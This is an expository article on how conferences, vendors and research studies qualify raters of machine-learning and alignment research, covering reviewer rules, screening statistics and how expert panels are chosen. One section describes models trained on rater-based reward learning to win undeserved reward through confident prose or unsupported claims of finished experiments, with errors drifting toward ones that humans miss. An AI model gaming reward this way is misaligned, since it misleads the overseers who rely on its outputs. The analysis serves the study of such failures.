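# Who counts as a qualified rater of alignment and machine-learning research

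## What a research rater does and how a qualification rule is judged

In peer review, researchers assess one another's work before a journal or conference publishes it. Machine learning relies heavily on peer review, and so does alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. Scientists now also use expert judgement of research to find out whether AI systems can produce good research, and companies buy it to train models. A research rater is anyone who scores, ranks or reviews research for one of these purposes, and a qualification criterion is the rule for who may serve as one. Raters are in short supply. According to *FLAWS* (2025), a benchmark of error-finding in scientific papers, submissions to leading machine-learning and AI conferences have grown more than tenfold in a decade.

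### Where raters work

Conferences need the most raters. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) received about 5,000 submissions in 2020 and had a main pool of 3,012 reviewers, according to *A Novice-Reviewer Experiment to Address Scarcity of Qualified Reviewers in Large Conferences* (Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues, 2020). Senior researchers called meta-reviewers worked above them, each overseeing roughly 20 submissions. No organiser can know 3,000 people personally, so conferences rely on general rules. In 2026, for instance, ICML required every paper's authors to nominate a qualified reciprocal reviewer, an author who reviews other submissions in return.

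Studies that evaluate AI-produced research use far fewer judges. Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, had two PhD researchers rate 2,000 research ideas generated by language models, and later had each of them choose between the two ideas in 30 pairs. With only two judges, the results depend heavily on who they are. Some studies avoid this problem by using benchmarks instead of judges. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI agents looked for ways to fix faults such as deception and sycophancy in a language model, and benchmarks chosen in advance were used to measure whether each fix worked. This is possible only when the measure can be specified before the research begins.

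The third setting is paid rating, in which vendors recruit, screen and pay experts to produce ratings or data for AI developers. Mercor's *Machine Learning Expert*, a standing advertisement, tells applicants that "your standards and expertise become the rubric that frontier AI is graded against". The work includes grading training code that a model has written, for example by checking whether test data has leaked into training or whether an experiment supports the conclusion drawn from it. Comparable projects have paid $70 to $120 an hour. A second Mercor advertisement, *AI Research Scientist*, offers $105 an hour for reviewing machine-learning papers and checking their code and logs against the reported results.

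The settings overlap. *PaperCritic* (2026) describes AI reviewers trained on reviews from ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, so whoever selected ICLR's reviewers also unintentionally selected who wrote the training data.

### Different tasks under one name

ICML asks its reviewers to score soundness, presentation, significance and originality from 1 to 4, then give an overall recommendation from 1 to 6. It warns them that soundness is distinct from impact, since an exciting paper can still be wrong. Reviewers also rate their confidence from 1 to 5, and they can honestly enter a 3 without having checked the mathematics carefully.

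Finding errors is the most concrete of the tasks, and reviewers in trials have missed most of them. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) ran a trial in which 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, were given papers with nine major errors deliberately inserted in each. On average, reviewers found between about 2.6 and 3 of the nine, depending on the paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on scholarly publishing. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review, reports that reviewers in controlled trials generally find a quarter to a third of the inserted errors or weaknesses. These were not machine-learning papers, and a reviewer who checks proofs or code might do better or worse.

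To judge soundness, a rater has to find a paper's errors and decide which undermine the main claim and which the authors could quickly fix. A reader who is good at spotting errors can still misjudge how serious they are. Judging novelty and importance requires knowledge of earlier work and a sense of what is worth doing, and competent people differ on these. Gu and colleagues trained a separate model to imitate each PhD researcher's preferences. The model trained on the second researcher's ratings ordered 80% of that researcher's validation pairs as that researcher had, while the model trained on the first researcher's ratings did so for 75% of the same pairs. This suggests that the two researchers' preferences overlapped substantially but not completely, though the data don't show whose taste was better.

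Predicting whether an idea will work is different because it has a right answer. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs of ideas from published papers and asked which had performed better on a set of benchmarks. They recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing, five for each of five topics. The researchers had strong publication records, averaging 18.6 papers each, and 68% had published on their assigned topic. The majority vote of the five was right on 48.9% of 45 pairs, about the same as chance. Choosing the most accurate person on each topic after the fact raised this to only 60%. With 45 pairs, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points either way, so the experts may have had a little skill that the test was too small to detect, but their publication records did not guarantee much.

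A criterion can therefore select for one of these abilities and miss another. Someone with a long publication list plausibly knows the literature, which helps in judging novelty. The list is weaker evidence that they will work through a proof line by line, and it is poor evidence that they can forecast results, judging by the figures above.

### How a rating becomes a reward signal

When ratings train a model, a rater's mistakes outlast the rating session. Gu and colleagues use a typical procedure. A researcher rates a fixed set of ideas on a five-point scale from −2 to 2, and a second model, called the reward model, learns from those ratings to predict what the researcher would think of other ideas. The developers then freeze the reward model and use its predictions to score new output from the model they want to improve, with no further input from the researcher. That model produces eight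 ideas per request, and training makes the ideas that score above the rest of their group more likely in future. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over 2,000 ratings, but the reward model learns consistent ones. If a rater habitually gives an extra point for confident prose, confident prose earns reward, and the trained model writes more of it whether or not the idea is any good. Gu and colleagues name polished descriptions, repackaged literature and unsupported claims of finished experiments as likely ways to collect undeserved reward, and they have another model rewrite each idea in neutral wording before scoring. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that later human review is unlikely to catch errors learned in this way, because training pushes the remaining mistakes towards those that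 people do not notice.

### Proxies, work samples and validity

Most qualification criteria are proxy criteria, which check something thought to go with good judgement, such as a degree or a publication count, rather than the judgement itself. In *Peer review*, an editorial in *BMC Medicine*, Alam and Patel (2015) wrote that their journal picked reviewers by reputation and expertise on the assumption that such people review well. They called this belief widespread and "untested", though it seemed to work.

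The alternative is a work-sample test, in which the candidate does a piece of the real job. Stelmakh and colleagues asked junior researchers to review one unpublished paper each and chose among them by the quality of the reviews. Only 12% of the 52 people they selected met the publication and reviewing requirements that ICML set for volunteers that year.

Qualification criteria can be compared by their validity, which is how closely a criterion or test score goes with the quality of the ratings a person later gives. Researchers usually express validity as a correlation, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. To collect such data, Callaham and Tercier (2007), in *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers*, surveyed 306 reviewers of a medical journal about their training and experience, then compared their answers with the marks editors had given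 to 2,856 of their reviews over four years. The result depends on how accurately the editors judged the reviews.

Personnel psychology gives a rough idea of how well a qualification test can predict later work. For jobs in general, the validity of work-sample tests is about 0.33 and that of structured interviews about 0.42, according to Master-HR's *New study providing updated validity estimates*, a vendor's summary that attributes the figures to Sackett and colleagues. A validity of 0.33 means that the test accounts for roughly a tenth of the variation in later performance. The older estimate for work samples was 0.54. In *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) say that earlier analysts inflated such values by adjusting too much for a real problem, which is that employers see the performance only of the people they hired,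 whose scores lie closer together than those of all applicants. Conferences and vendors have the same problem, because they rarely see ratings from the people they turned away.

Inter-rater agreement, meaning how often raters give the same verdict on the same work, does not show that the verdict is right, though it is a tempting substitute because it is much easier to measure. In the forecasting experiment of Wen and colleagues, individual experts agreed with the majority of their group 75.1% of the time, but the majority was right on fewer than half of the pairs. The agreement figure is also inflated, because each expert's own vote helps to form the majority. Five people tossing coins would agree with their majority about 69% of the time.

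### A worked example

A screen's sensitivity is the share of competent applicants it passes, and its specificity is the share of incompetent applicants it rejects. The base rate is the share of all applicants who are competent.

Suppose a vendor has 1,000 applicants, of whom 200 are competent (a base rate of 0.2). Its screen has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, which most employers would be happy with. The screen passes 160 of the 200 competent applicants and 80 of the 800 others, so a third of the 240 raters in the resulting pool should have failed.

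The share of unfit raters in a pool depends heavily on how many applicants are competent. If a screen passes 80% of competent applicants and 10% of the others, then 1,000 applicants, 500 of them competent, would yield 400 competent raters and 50 unfit ones, or one unfit rater in nine. With only 50 competent applicants, the screen would pass 40 competent people and 95 others, so most of the pool would be unfit. An open advertisement that attracts many unqualified people can therefore raise the share of unfit raters even if the test stays the same.

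Suppose the vendor adds a second screen of the same quality and keeps only those who pass both. If the two screens are independent, the combined sensitivity falls to 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The combined specificity rises to 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, by the formula for tests in series in *Time for a diagnostic sea-change*, an article on tropical diseases. That leaves 128 competent raters and 8 others. About 94% of the pool is now competent, but the vendor has lost 72 of the 200 competent applicants. The vendor could instead accept anyone who passes either screen, which would keep nearly all the competent applicants but admit many others.

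| Rule | Competent people passed (of 200) | Incompetent people passed (of 800) | Incompetent share of the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| One screen | 160 | 80 | 33% |
| Both screens, independent | 128 | 8 | 6% |
| Both screens, correlation 0.5 | 144 | 44 | 23% |
| Both screens, fully overlapping | 160 | 80 | 33% |
| Either screen, independent | 192 | 152 | 44% |

A stricter rule yields a smaller pool with a higher share of competent raters, and the second row of the table has the best balance of the two. That result depends on the two screens being independent, which is a strong assumption. It means that, among competent and incompetent applicants separately, passing the first screen makes a person no more likely to pass the second. Medical statisticians are wary of this assumption. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* describes it as tenable only for tests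 that rest on different biology, such as inspecting tissue by eye and testing for genetic material. A doctorate and a publication count are unlikely to meet that standard because both follow from the same academic career, and someone can have both, and so pass both screens, without being able to judge a paper.

As the middle rows of the table show, the second screen leaves 44 incompetent raters when the correlation within each group is 0.5, compared with 8 if the screens are assumed to be independent. If the screens overlap completely, the second one removes no one else. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* recommends trying low, moderate and high correlations when no data exist, and a vendor or conference could do the same before paying for another round of screening. Correlated errors also weaken panels of judges. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a panel of nine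 AI judges whose errors coincided so often that the panel was worth about two independent votes.

Sensitivity and specificity are hard to measure because someone must already know which applicants are competent. For error-finding, examiners can partly solve this with gold items, which are test questions whose right answers they know, such as a paper with planted mistakes. Judgements of novelty and importance have no such answer key. Alignment research also includes what Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which lack clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Competence must also be defined for a particular task, since the 200 people who can find errors may not be the same 200 who can tell which idea will work.

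How strict a qualification rule should be depends on what happens to a bad rating. At a conference, several reviewers read each paper and a meta-reviewer weighs their opinions, so one weak review may do limited harm, while a shortage of reviewers affects everybody. Ratings that train a model have less protection. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a reward that systematically marks down good work tends to delay learning, while one that favors bad work in a way the model can exploit may leave the model stuck at a poor level or make the training collapse. A buyer of training ratings therefore has more reason than a conference to accept the loss of 72 competent applicants, provided that the second screen measures something the first one missed.

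## Conference rules on who may review

According to the ICML peer-review FAQ for 2026, a reviewer must have research experience equivalent to that of a second-year graduate student in machine learning or a related field, and must have been a primary author of at least two peer-reviewed papers in a related venue. The FAQ lists 15 such venues, including the main conferences in computer vision and language processing, but others may count.

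ICML lets each candidate decide what "primary author" means because the meaning can vary between areas of machine learning. Some theory papers, for instance, list their authors alphabetically, so the order of names does not show who did most of the work. Candidates do not need reviewing experience, but ICML strongly encourages first-time reviewers to find a mentor, such as a research adviser or manager, who has reviewed before and agrees to oversee them.

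The ICML organisers ask for research experience so that reviewers can evaluate a paper's methods, interpret its results and compare its contribution with earlier work. They ask for authorship so that reviewers understand peer review, "at least from the side of the authors", and know how to write reviews and correspond with authors. Two published papers show only that someone has been through peer review twice, and ICML does not present them as evidence that the person can find errors in other people's work. That ability has to come from research experience. The FAQ specifies a level of experience but no way to measure it.

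Meta-reviewers, whom ICML calls area chairs, must be at least as senior as a junior faculty member, such as an assistant professor, or hold an equivalent position in industry. They also need substantial reviewing experience, which ICML does not require of ordinary reviewers, and either expertise or broad knowledge in several major areas of machine learning. ICML requires seniority and reviewing experience because area chairs oversee several reviewers and give them feedback, and breadth because they judge how important a paper is relative to earlier work and recommend whether to accept it.

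### How ICML applies its rule

The ICML call for papers requires authors to nominate a reciprocal reviewer for each paper. Since 2026, one person can fill that role for at most two submissions. Anyone who has authored four or more submissions must also agree to review, unless they already serve as an area chair or organiser. The programme chairs, who run the selection of papers, may lower the threshold from four to three if reviewers run short.

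A submission does not have to designate a reviewer if none of its authors qualifies, or if every qualified author is organising the conference or has reached the cap. Authors claim this exemption on the abstract form. Volunteers and reviewers designated on other submissions still have to review exempt papers.

According to ICML, its chairs planned to check reviewers' qualifications in the few days after the deadline for full papers. Reviewers had to complete a registration form by 29 January 2026, one day after that deadline. The chairs would compare the registered reviewers with the criteria on 30 January, remove those who fell short, and settle the remaining cases by 3 February. They did not penalise authors who had nominated an unqualified person in good faith. They also reserved the right to broaden the criteria, which they could do after seeing how many people met them. Someone who failed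 the published rule might then still have to review.

The chairs might need that right because designated reviewers alone could be too few. ICML aims to give each reviewer five or six papers, and its area-chair instructions call for four reviewers per submission, so ICML needs about 0.67 to 0.8 reviewers per submission. It would have more than enough if every submission designated a different person, but only 0.5 per submission if every designated person covered two, and exempt papers would lower that figure further. Volunteers, and prolific authors whom no paper has designated, would have to make up the difference.

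ICML can desk-reject an author's own papers (reject them without review) if that author reviews late or very badly. The top 25% of reviewers receive free registration, according to ICML. Qualifying mostly brings extra work, however, and an author who would rather not review can interpret "primary author" narrowly. An eager but inexperienced author can also interpret it broadly enough to qualify.

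### What other conferences require

ICLR requires less of reviewers for its 2027 conference. A reviewer needs one accepted paper at any of 25 listed conferences and journals, and the author guidelines do not specify a position in the author list. ICLR determines eligibility from authors' profiles on OpenReview, the website it uses to manage submissions, and may desk-reject papers over incorrect profile information. Each submission needs at least one author registered to review three or more papers, and anyone with three or more submissions must review at least six.

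ACL Rolling Review reviews papers for the main conferences in computational linguistics. *Changes to reviewer volunteering requirement and incentives in May 2025 cycle* (2025) gives its most recent published definition of a qualified reviewer. A reviewer needs three papers, two of them at main ACL events or in Findings, a companion series for accepted papers outside the main programme. The third can come from anywhere in the ACL Anthology, the field's online archive, or from a major machine-learning or AI venue. The organisers want reviewers with a record in the field because each scientific community has its own norms, and authors get frustrated when reviewers judge them by another community's standards. This purpose differs from ICML's, since an excellent researcher from another field could understand a paper well and still fail the rule.

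ACL Rolling Review has also stopped relying on nominations. Some large laboratories had nominated the same senior author for all their submissions, and so received far more reviewing than they contributed. *Incentives 2026* (2025) requires all authors to register as reviewers or area chairs, unless they already hold a more senior role, and the organisers then assign work according to qualifications. A paper may be desk-rejected automatically if any author fails to register. Area chairs need extensive reviewing experience, six papers (at least four of them at main ACL events or in Findings), and either a doctorate or a main-conference paper more than five years old.

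CVPR, the main computer-vision conference, adds authors to its reviewer pool automatically, and its programme chairs check their qualifications later. Its 2026 author guidelines give no minimum number of papers. Authors who are new to computer vision or work outside it can request an exemption.

The 2026 handbook for NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, describes reviewers' duties at length but contains no minimum publication count. NeurIPS expects reviewers to check whether each assigned paper falls within their expertise and to tell the area chair if they do not feel qualified. AAAI runs a general AI conference, and its reviewer recruitment form, online by April 2024, says the ideal candidate has published at AAAI or a related top-tier conference and has finished or nearly finished a doctorate. The form allows exceptions for outstanding people, such as those who have published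 consistently at these conferences in the past two or three years. AAAI's requirements for later conferences may differ.

| Body and edition | Minimum papers | Venues accepted | Seniority | Past reviewing | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2026 | 2 as primary author | Related peer-reviewed venues; open list | Equivalent to a second-year graduate student | Not required | Authors nominate; programme chairs remove the unqualified |
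| ICLR 2027 | 1 | 25 listed venues | None stated | None stated | Organisers, from OpenReview profiles |
| ACL Rolling Review, May 2025 rule | 3 | 2 at main ACL events or in Findings; 1 more there, elsewhere in the Anthology or at a major AI venue | None stated | None stated | Organisers, after all authors register |
| CVPR 2026 | None stated | None listed | Newcomers exempt | None stated | Programme chairs, after automatic enrolment |
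| NeurIPS 2026 handbook | None stated | None listed | None stated | None stated | Reviewers flag unsuitable papers to area chairs |
| AAAI form, online by April 2024 | No number; publishing history preferred | AAAI and related top-tier conferences | Doctorate finished or nearly finished, with exceptions | Newcomers to AAAI reviewing welcome | Not stated |

These differences affect who may review. A researcher who was fourth author on a single NeurIPS paper qualifies at ICLR but not at ICML or ACL Rolling Review. A doctoral student with two first-author papers at CVPR qualifies at ICML and ICLR but not at ACL Rolling Review, which requires work in computational linguistics. Someone with two Findings papers and one NeurIPS paper, all as a middle author, meets the ACL Rolling Review rule but fails ICML's on most readings of "primary author". Smaller conferences can be stricter. According to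 CoRL's *Instruction for reviews*, reviewers for that robot-learning conference "ideally" have at least three first-author papers.

All the publication rules are proxy criteria, and none of the six bodies' published requirements includes a sample review like those used in the ICML 2020 recruiting experiment. ACL Rolling Review lets a qualified reviewer mentor a sub-reviewer who does the review in their place, so the person who writes a review may not meet the publication criterion. NeurIPS forbids sub-reviewing, even to train a junior student, because it cannot check conflicts of interest for people outside its system and because sub-reviewers cannot join the discussion of the paper.

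### Matching reviewers to papers

A researcher who meets the general criteria may still know too little to review a particular paper. Conferences therefore also check reviewers' expertise for each submission, using software, reviewers' own claims and the judgement of area chairs.

The software produces an affinity score, which estimates how closely a submission matches a reviewer's previous work. ICML tells reviewers to keep the list of papers representing their expertise up to date and to include only relevant ones. Reviewers then bid by looking through abstracts and marking the papers they would like to review. In 2026 some ICML reviewers ended up bidding on papers far outside their field. The organisers said these reviewers had probably joined as late replacements, after the first scores had been calculated. ICML planned to calculate new scores after the paper deadline.

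Some conferences also ask reviewers to name their subjects. *Access the Review System*, the instructions for IJCNN, a neural-network conference in 2027, asks reviewers to choose one primary subject and up to three secondary ones. The organisers say a broad choice of secondary subjects helps them cover all the submissions. But it also encourages reviewers to claim subjects they know less well.

An algorithm then assigns papers to reviewers. At CVPR, area chairs first suggest several reviewers per paper with the help of OpenReview's matching software, and the algorithm takes account of those suggestions, each reviewer's workload and conflicts of interest. Such algorithms typically choose the assignment with the highest total score. Suppose reviewer A has an affinity of 0.9 with paper 1 and 0.8 with paper 2, reviewer B has 0.7 and 0.1, and each can take one paper. A is the better match for both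 papers, but giving paper 2 to A and paper 1 to B produces the highest total, 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5, so paper 1 goes to its second-best match. If A drops out, B becomes the best available reviewer for paper 2 with a score of 0.1. A reviewer can therefore rank high for a paper without being competent to judge it, especially in a small field.

ICML area chairs must check that each submission has four qualified reviewers, but the instructions set no minimum affinity score for eligibility. Area chairs may replace only two reviewers per submission without a senior colleague's approval, because the assignment algorithm also balances other factors. If reviewers don't submit their reviews, the area chair recruits emergency reviewers and, as a last resort, can review the paper. An area chair who does not know the topic will find it hard to tell whether the assigned reviewers do. According to its *Refining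 the Review Cycle*, NeurIPS planned for 2026 to give each area chair papers from a single subject area where possible, mainly so that area chairs could apply consistent standards.

Reviewers assess their own fit again when they submit a review. The NeurIPS form, like ICML's, includes a confidence score, and the lowest mark means the review is an educated guess about a paper outside the reviewer's area or hard to understand. Area chairs could use the score as a late eligibility test, though the same handbook advises them to judge the review itself, since the score "may be more a measure of personality".

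Bids are open to abuse as well as error. A reviewer can bid on a paper because a friend wrote it, and NeurIPS reports that a small number of reviewers have bid deceptively in past years. Reciprocal reviewers have papers of their own under review, so they can trade favours. In a letter about its 2027 conference, AAAI (2026) describes measures against two-cycles, in which two people review each other's papers. The matching algorithm bans two-cycles that result from mutual bids. It allows those that arise without bids, for instance because very few people work on a topic, but gives them a heavy penalty when assigning papers. Organisers will audit the reviews in any remaining two-cycles for unusual or unsupported scores. These can include pairs who bid on each other's papers, if one of them joined later as an emergency reviewer.

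### When submissions outgrow reviewers

Su and Su, who oversee research integrity at ICML, write in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews* that the pool of good reviewers has grown much more slowly than the number of submissions. ICML may have received around 25,000 papers in 2026, since Library Learning Space (2026) put the 497 papers that ICML rejected over language-model use in reviews at roughly 2% of submissions.

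ACL Rolling Review, in computational linguistics, is the clearest example of a conference body loosening its rule. Until May 2025, it required reviewers to have three papers at main ACL events or in Findings. After complaints that this was too strict, it began to accept one of the three from a wider range of venues. At the same time, it followed CVPR in making every qualified author liable to review. A simulation on earlier data suggested that this would reduce the average load to about four papers per reviewer.

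A year later the new system ran short. ACL Rolling Review's *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* (2026) gives these figures:

| 2026 cycle | Submissions | Reviewers | Area chairs | Submissions per reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 10,518 | 8,633 | 1,415 | 1.22 |
| May | 17,087 | 10,636 | 1,424 | 1.61 |

Submissions rose by 62% between the two cycles, reviewers by 23% and area chairs by less than 1%. If each paper needs three reviews and each reviewer writes four, the January submissions required about 7,900 reviewers, fewer than the organisers had. The May submissions required about 12,800, roughly 2,200 more than they had. Without extra reviewers, each reviewer would have had an average of 4.8 papers.

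The organisers lowered the qualification threshold and gave more work to authors with several submissions. They had also considered giving all qualified authors the same load. In their letter, they acknowledge that the changes may harm review quality, but they do not give the new threshold. They could not have decided much earlier, because they need several days after the deadline to work out which authors qualify. They refused requests for lighter loads but let authors withdraw their papers without the usual penalty.

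Compulsory reviewing had given CVPR a better ratio of reviewers to submissions in 2025. Voxel51's *Opening remarks from CVPR 2025*, a company blog post, reports 12,593 reviewers for 13,008 submissions, or almost one each, in the policy's first year. ACL Rolling Review had only 0.62 reviewers per submission in May 2026, even though it also required all qualified authors to review. Once every qualified author is reviewing, a conference that needs more reviewers has to recruit people other than its authors or change the definition of "qualified".

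ICLR has widened its definition of a qualified reviewer. For 2026, one paper at ICLR, NeurIPS, ICML or an equivalent journal qualified someone to review. The 2027 list adds conferences in language, vision, robotics and general AI, so a roboticist who has never published at a machine-learning conference can now qualify. ICLR also limits demand for reviews. Nobody may be an author on more than 20 submissions, and each author may have at most one submission on which no author is eligible to review.

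The one-paper limit responds to a large group of papers that use reviewers without supplying any. About 20% of submissions to ICLR 2026 had no author among the conference's reviewers or chairs, according to ICLR's announcement of the new policies. The organisers desk-rejected a quarter of these and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers whose authors did serve, though some were excellent. The 20% is based on who served, so it may include papers whose authors were qualified but did not review. The acceptance figures suggest that a team's publication record helps predict the quality of its next paper, but they don't show how well its members would have reviewed.

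An unqualified team with several papers can now submit those beyond the limit only if it adds a qualified co-author to each. ICLR acknowledges that this gives qualified researchers a reason to offer "gift authorships" on work to which they contributed nothing, and it has asked people to report such arrangements. The 2027 rule counts any accepted paper at a listed venue, so a person who receives undeserved credit on one will also meet the publication test for reviewers at the next conference that uses the same rule.

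## How studies of AI-produced research choose their expert judges

Researchers who study AI-produced ideas, plans or papers usually pick their own judges, often a few dozen or fewer, and describe them afterwards, whereas conferences publish their qualification rules before anyone reviews a paper. The researchers nearly always call their judges experts. Some set a minimum publication record, as ICLR does. Others choose among applicants, let people decide what they can judge, or report the judges' records without stating a rule.

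In *Evolving Idea Graphs with Learnable Edits-and-Commits for Multi-Agent Scientific Ideation*, Dong, Li and Lin (2026) asked 12 reviewers to compare research proposals from their system, in which several AI agents draft a proposal together, with proposals from six other systems. Each reviewer had to have at least two publications in a relevant area, such as machine learning or AI for science. Unlike ICML's two-paper rule, this requirement doesn't specify author position or venue. *ScholarEval* (Moussa, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) required only one published paper in their field from the 18 people who tried out its software, which gives feedback on research ideas. They also had to be doctoral students or more senior.

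For *FARS*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026) advertised on social media for volunteers to review 166 machine-learning papers written by their automated system. They accepted 88 of 583 applicants, judging them mainly on how well their research areas matched the papers' topics, their academic standing and their reviewing experience. They give no threshold for any of these criteria. Requiring some reviewing experience would have excluded few applicants, since 503 said they had reviewed before.

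Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, left more of the decision to the judges. They emailed scientists, sent those interested a list of ten papers, and asked which ones they felt qualified to assess. The 45 who took part judged individual criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. Huang, Cucerzan and colleagues (2025), in *Idea2Plan*, asked eight doctoral students and researchers each to choose one paper from their own area and rate how accurately a language model had extracted a research plan from it.

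*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) states no minimum qualifications for its reviewers. In the study, 43 researchers carried out ideas written either by people or by a language model, and 58 reviewers scored the results without knowing the source of each idea. The paper describes "basic profile screening" and interviews for the people who carried out the ideas, but not for the reviewers.

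| Study | Stated criterion | How it was checked | Judges | Reported profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | "Highly qualified"; no minimum | No screening of reviewers described | 58 | Median 11 papers and 287 citations; mean topic familiarity 3.2 out of 5 |
| Tang and colleagues | Topic match, academic standing, reviewing experience | Applicants' questionnaire answers | 88 selected, 55 took part | Mostly doctoral students; 82% of the 88 had reviewed more than 20 papers |
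| Dong and colleagues | At least two relevant publications | Not described | 12 | 7 doctoral students, 2 postdocs, 2 research assistants, 1 assistant professor |
| Moussa and colleagues, dataset check | Expertise in one of four fields | Not described | 6 | Doctoral students, postdocs and professors |
| Moussa and colleagues, user study | Doctoral student or above, with at least one paper | Publication "verified" | 18 | 8 in computer science, 4 in neuroscience, 4 in chemistry, 2 in ecology |
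| Kim and colleagues | Expertise in the paper's subfield | Scientists identified papers they felt qualified to judge | 45 | 23 faculty, 7 research scientists, 6 postdocs, 9 doctoral students |
| Huang and colleagues, plan check | "Expertise in AI" | Each expert chose a paper from their own area | 8 | Doctoral students and researchers |

### What the experts were asked to do

The reviewers recruited by Si, Tang and Dong and their colleagues assessed ideas or papers produced at least partly by AI systems. The six experts in the dataset check by Moussa and colleagues instead reviewed 117 ideas that a language model had extracted from human-written papers, and corrected any that misrepresented the original. All six also co-wrote *ScholarEval*, and one was a leader of the project. Checking an extract against its source requires knowledge of the field, but it does not show that someone can tell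 whether a new idea is worth pursuing.

Researchers also disagree about how close an expert's field must be to the work. In reviewing earlier studies, Kim and colleagues decided that *ReviewScore* had not used domain experts. Its annotators were 15 graduate students in AI who assessed points from reviews of ICLR papers, but they did not specialise in each paper's subfield. Kim and colleagues' own panel included nine students, so they did not object to students as such. Some of the other panels in the table might not meet this standard either.

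Some reviewers on the panel assembled by Dong and colleagues may have lacked the expertise to judge the proposals they were given. Half of the 24 sets of proposals came from LiveIdeaBench, a benchmark that asks for research ideas based on scientific keywords, and one of its prompts is about parasites. Four of the 12 reviewers worked mainly on AI for science, and the others on machine learning, language models or AI agents. Dong and colleagues matched reviewers to topics and required at least moderate familiarity "whenever possible", but they do not report how often this was possible. A reviewer with two machine-learning papers could meet the selection criterion and still be unable to tell whether a proposal about parasites was original.

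### How judges select themselves

Tang and colleagues selected 88 reviewers, but only 55 submitted a review. The reported profile covers all 88, of whom 72 (82%) had reviewed more than 20 papers. Among the 55 who submitted a review, that share could be anywhere from 71% (39 of 55), if all 33 people who dropped out had that much experience, to 100%, if all 16 less experienced people dropped out.

The volunteers also chose which papers to review, with a limit of three reviewers per paper. People's judgment of their own competence is probably more accurate than an algorithm's estimate, so this may have produced better matches than central assignment. But it left 26 papers with no reviews and 45 with only one.

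Letting volunteers choose which papers to review seems to have affected the scores. Nobody gave a rating above 6, the acceptance threshold on the scale that Tang and colleagues borrowed from ICLR. Of the 45 papers with only one reviewer, 14 (31%) received a 6. On papers with two or three reviewers, about 15% of the ratings were 6. Some volunteers may have picked papers they already liked, or lenient reviewers may have claimed papers that others avoided. Of the 16 papers whose average reached the acceptance threshold, 14 had a single reviewer. Tang and colleagues warn that sparse reviewing inflates the number of papers that reach the threshold.

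Recruitment can also attract people with a particular attitude to AI. Participants in the user study by Moussa and colleagues rated their own use of AI in research at 7.2 out of 10 on average. The researchers acknowledge that this may have raised the scores, but argue that it does not affect the blind comparison between their software and a rival product. That is reasonable because enthusiasm for AI should help both products. Raised scores would be a more serious problem for a study that claimed AI-produced papers were good enough to publish, because that claim depends on the absolute score.

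Dong and colleagues recruited unpaid volunteers from their own academic network. They limited favouritism by removing the names of the systems and shuffling the proposals, but a colleague who knows the project may still recognise its proposals by their style. Si and colleagues recruited through social media, direct approaches and conferences, and paid $50 per review, or about $57 an hour at the average review time of 52.5 minutes. Payment may attract people with no particular interest in the result, but it can also attract people who exaggerate their qualifications.

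### The original author as judge

Some studies ask the person who did the original research to be the judge, so they don't have to find another specialist. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues had researchers assess AI agents' attempts at questions those researchers had already studied in unpublished work. Because the work was unpublished, an agent was less likely to have seen the answer.

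Someone who has worked on a question for months has an advantage in judging an agent's answer to it. They know which obvious approaches fail and which datasets are unreliable, and they can notice when the agent has answered an easier question than the one it was given. An outside expert would have to work this out during the review, and half the reviewers in the study by Si and colleagues spent 45 minutes or less.

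But the author also has a stake in the result. If an agent reaches a good answer in a few days, the author's own work may look less impressive. The author may also mark down an approach because it differs from their own. They could also score too generously, since an attempt that reaches their conclusion will look right to them even if the reasoning is poor. Blinding helps little because authors recognise their own work. It is therefore hard to tell whether an author's scores are too high or too low, and averaging the scores of only a few authors won't remove the bias.

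Researchers who rate feedback on their own work can judge some aspects of it better than others. In the user study by Moussa and colleagues, each participant submitted an idea and rated the software's feedback on it. Participants were the best judges of whether the software had understood their idea, but they were less reliable on whether a criticism was correct, because people tend to defend their ideas. The blind comparison of two products offers some protection against this bias, unless one product criticised ideas more harshly than the other. In a survey by Liang and colleagues, more than 300 researchers rated AI feedback on their own manuscripts. Kim and colleagues count this survey as only partly an expert assessment, because the researchers rated the usefulness of the feedback as a whole and not the quality of each comment.

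Reviewers who built the AI system benefit from high scores. *FARS* lists two of its own authors among its reviewers, but does not report how many reviews they wrote or what the results look like without them. The 55 reviewers wrote about five reviews each, so these two may have contributed around ten of the 282. Even if they had given a 6 every time, this would have raised the average of 3.17 by only about 0.1. Their reviews could have made more difference to the list of best papers, where one favourable review was often enough.

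A study can keep much of the author's knowledge while reducing the effect of their stake. Before seeing any attempt, the author could write down what a good answer must contain and which mistakes to look for. Independent specialists could then score the attempts. Huang and colleagues use a similar method without involving the authors. A language model turns the plan behind a published paper into yes/no questions, and graders check a new plan against them.

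A list of grading questions can favour the original approach. *Idea2Plan* grades a plan partly on whether it cites a particular paper on jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safety rules) or similar work. A sound plan might draw on different literature and lose marks, so independent specialists should be free to overrule the list. The original author's opinion should count most on matters of fact, such as whether a method has already failed, and less on whether a different approach has merit.

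### What the reports leave out

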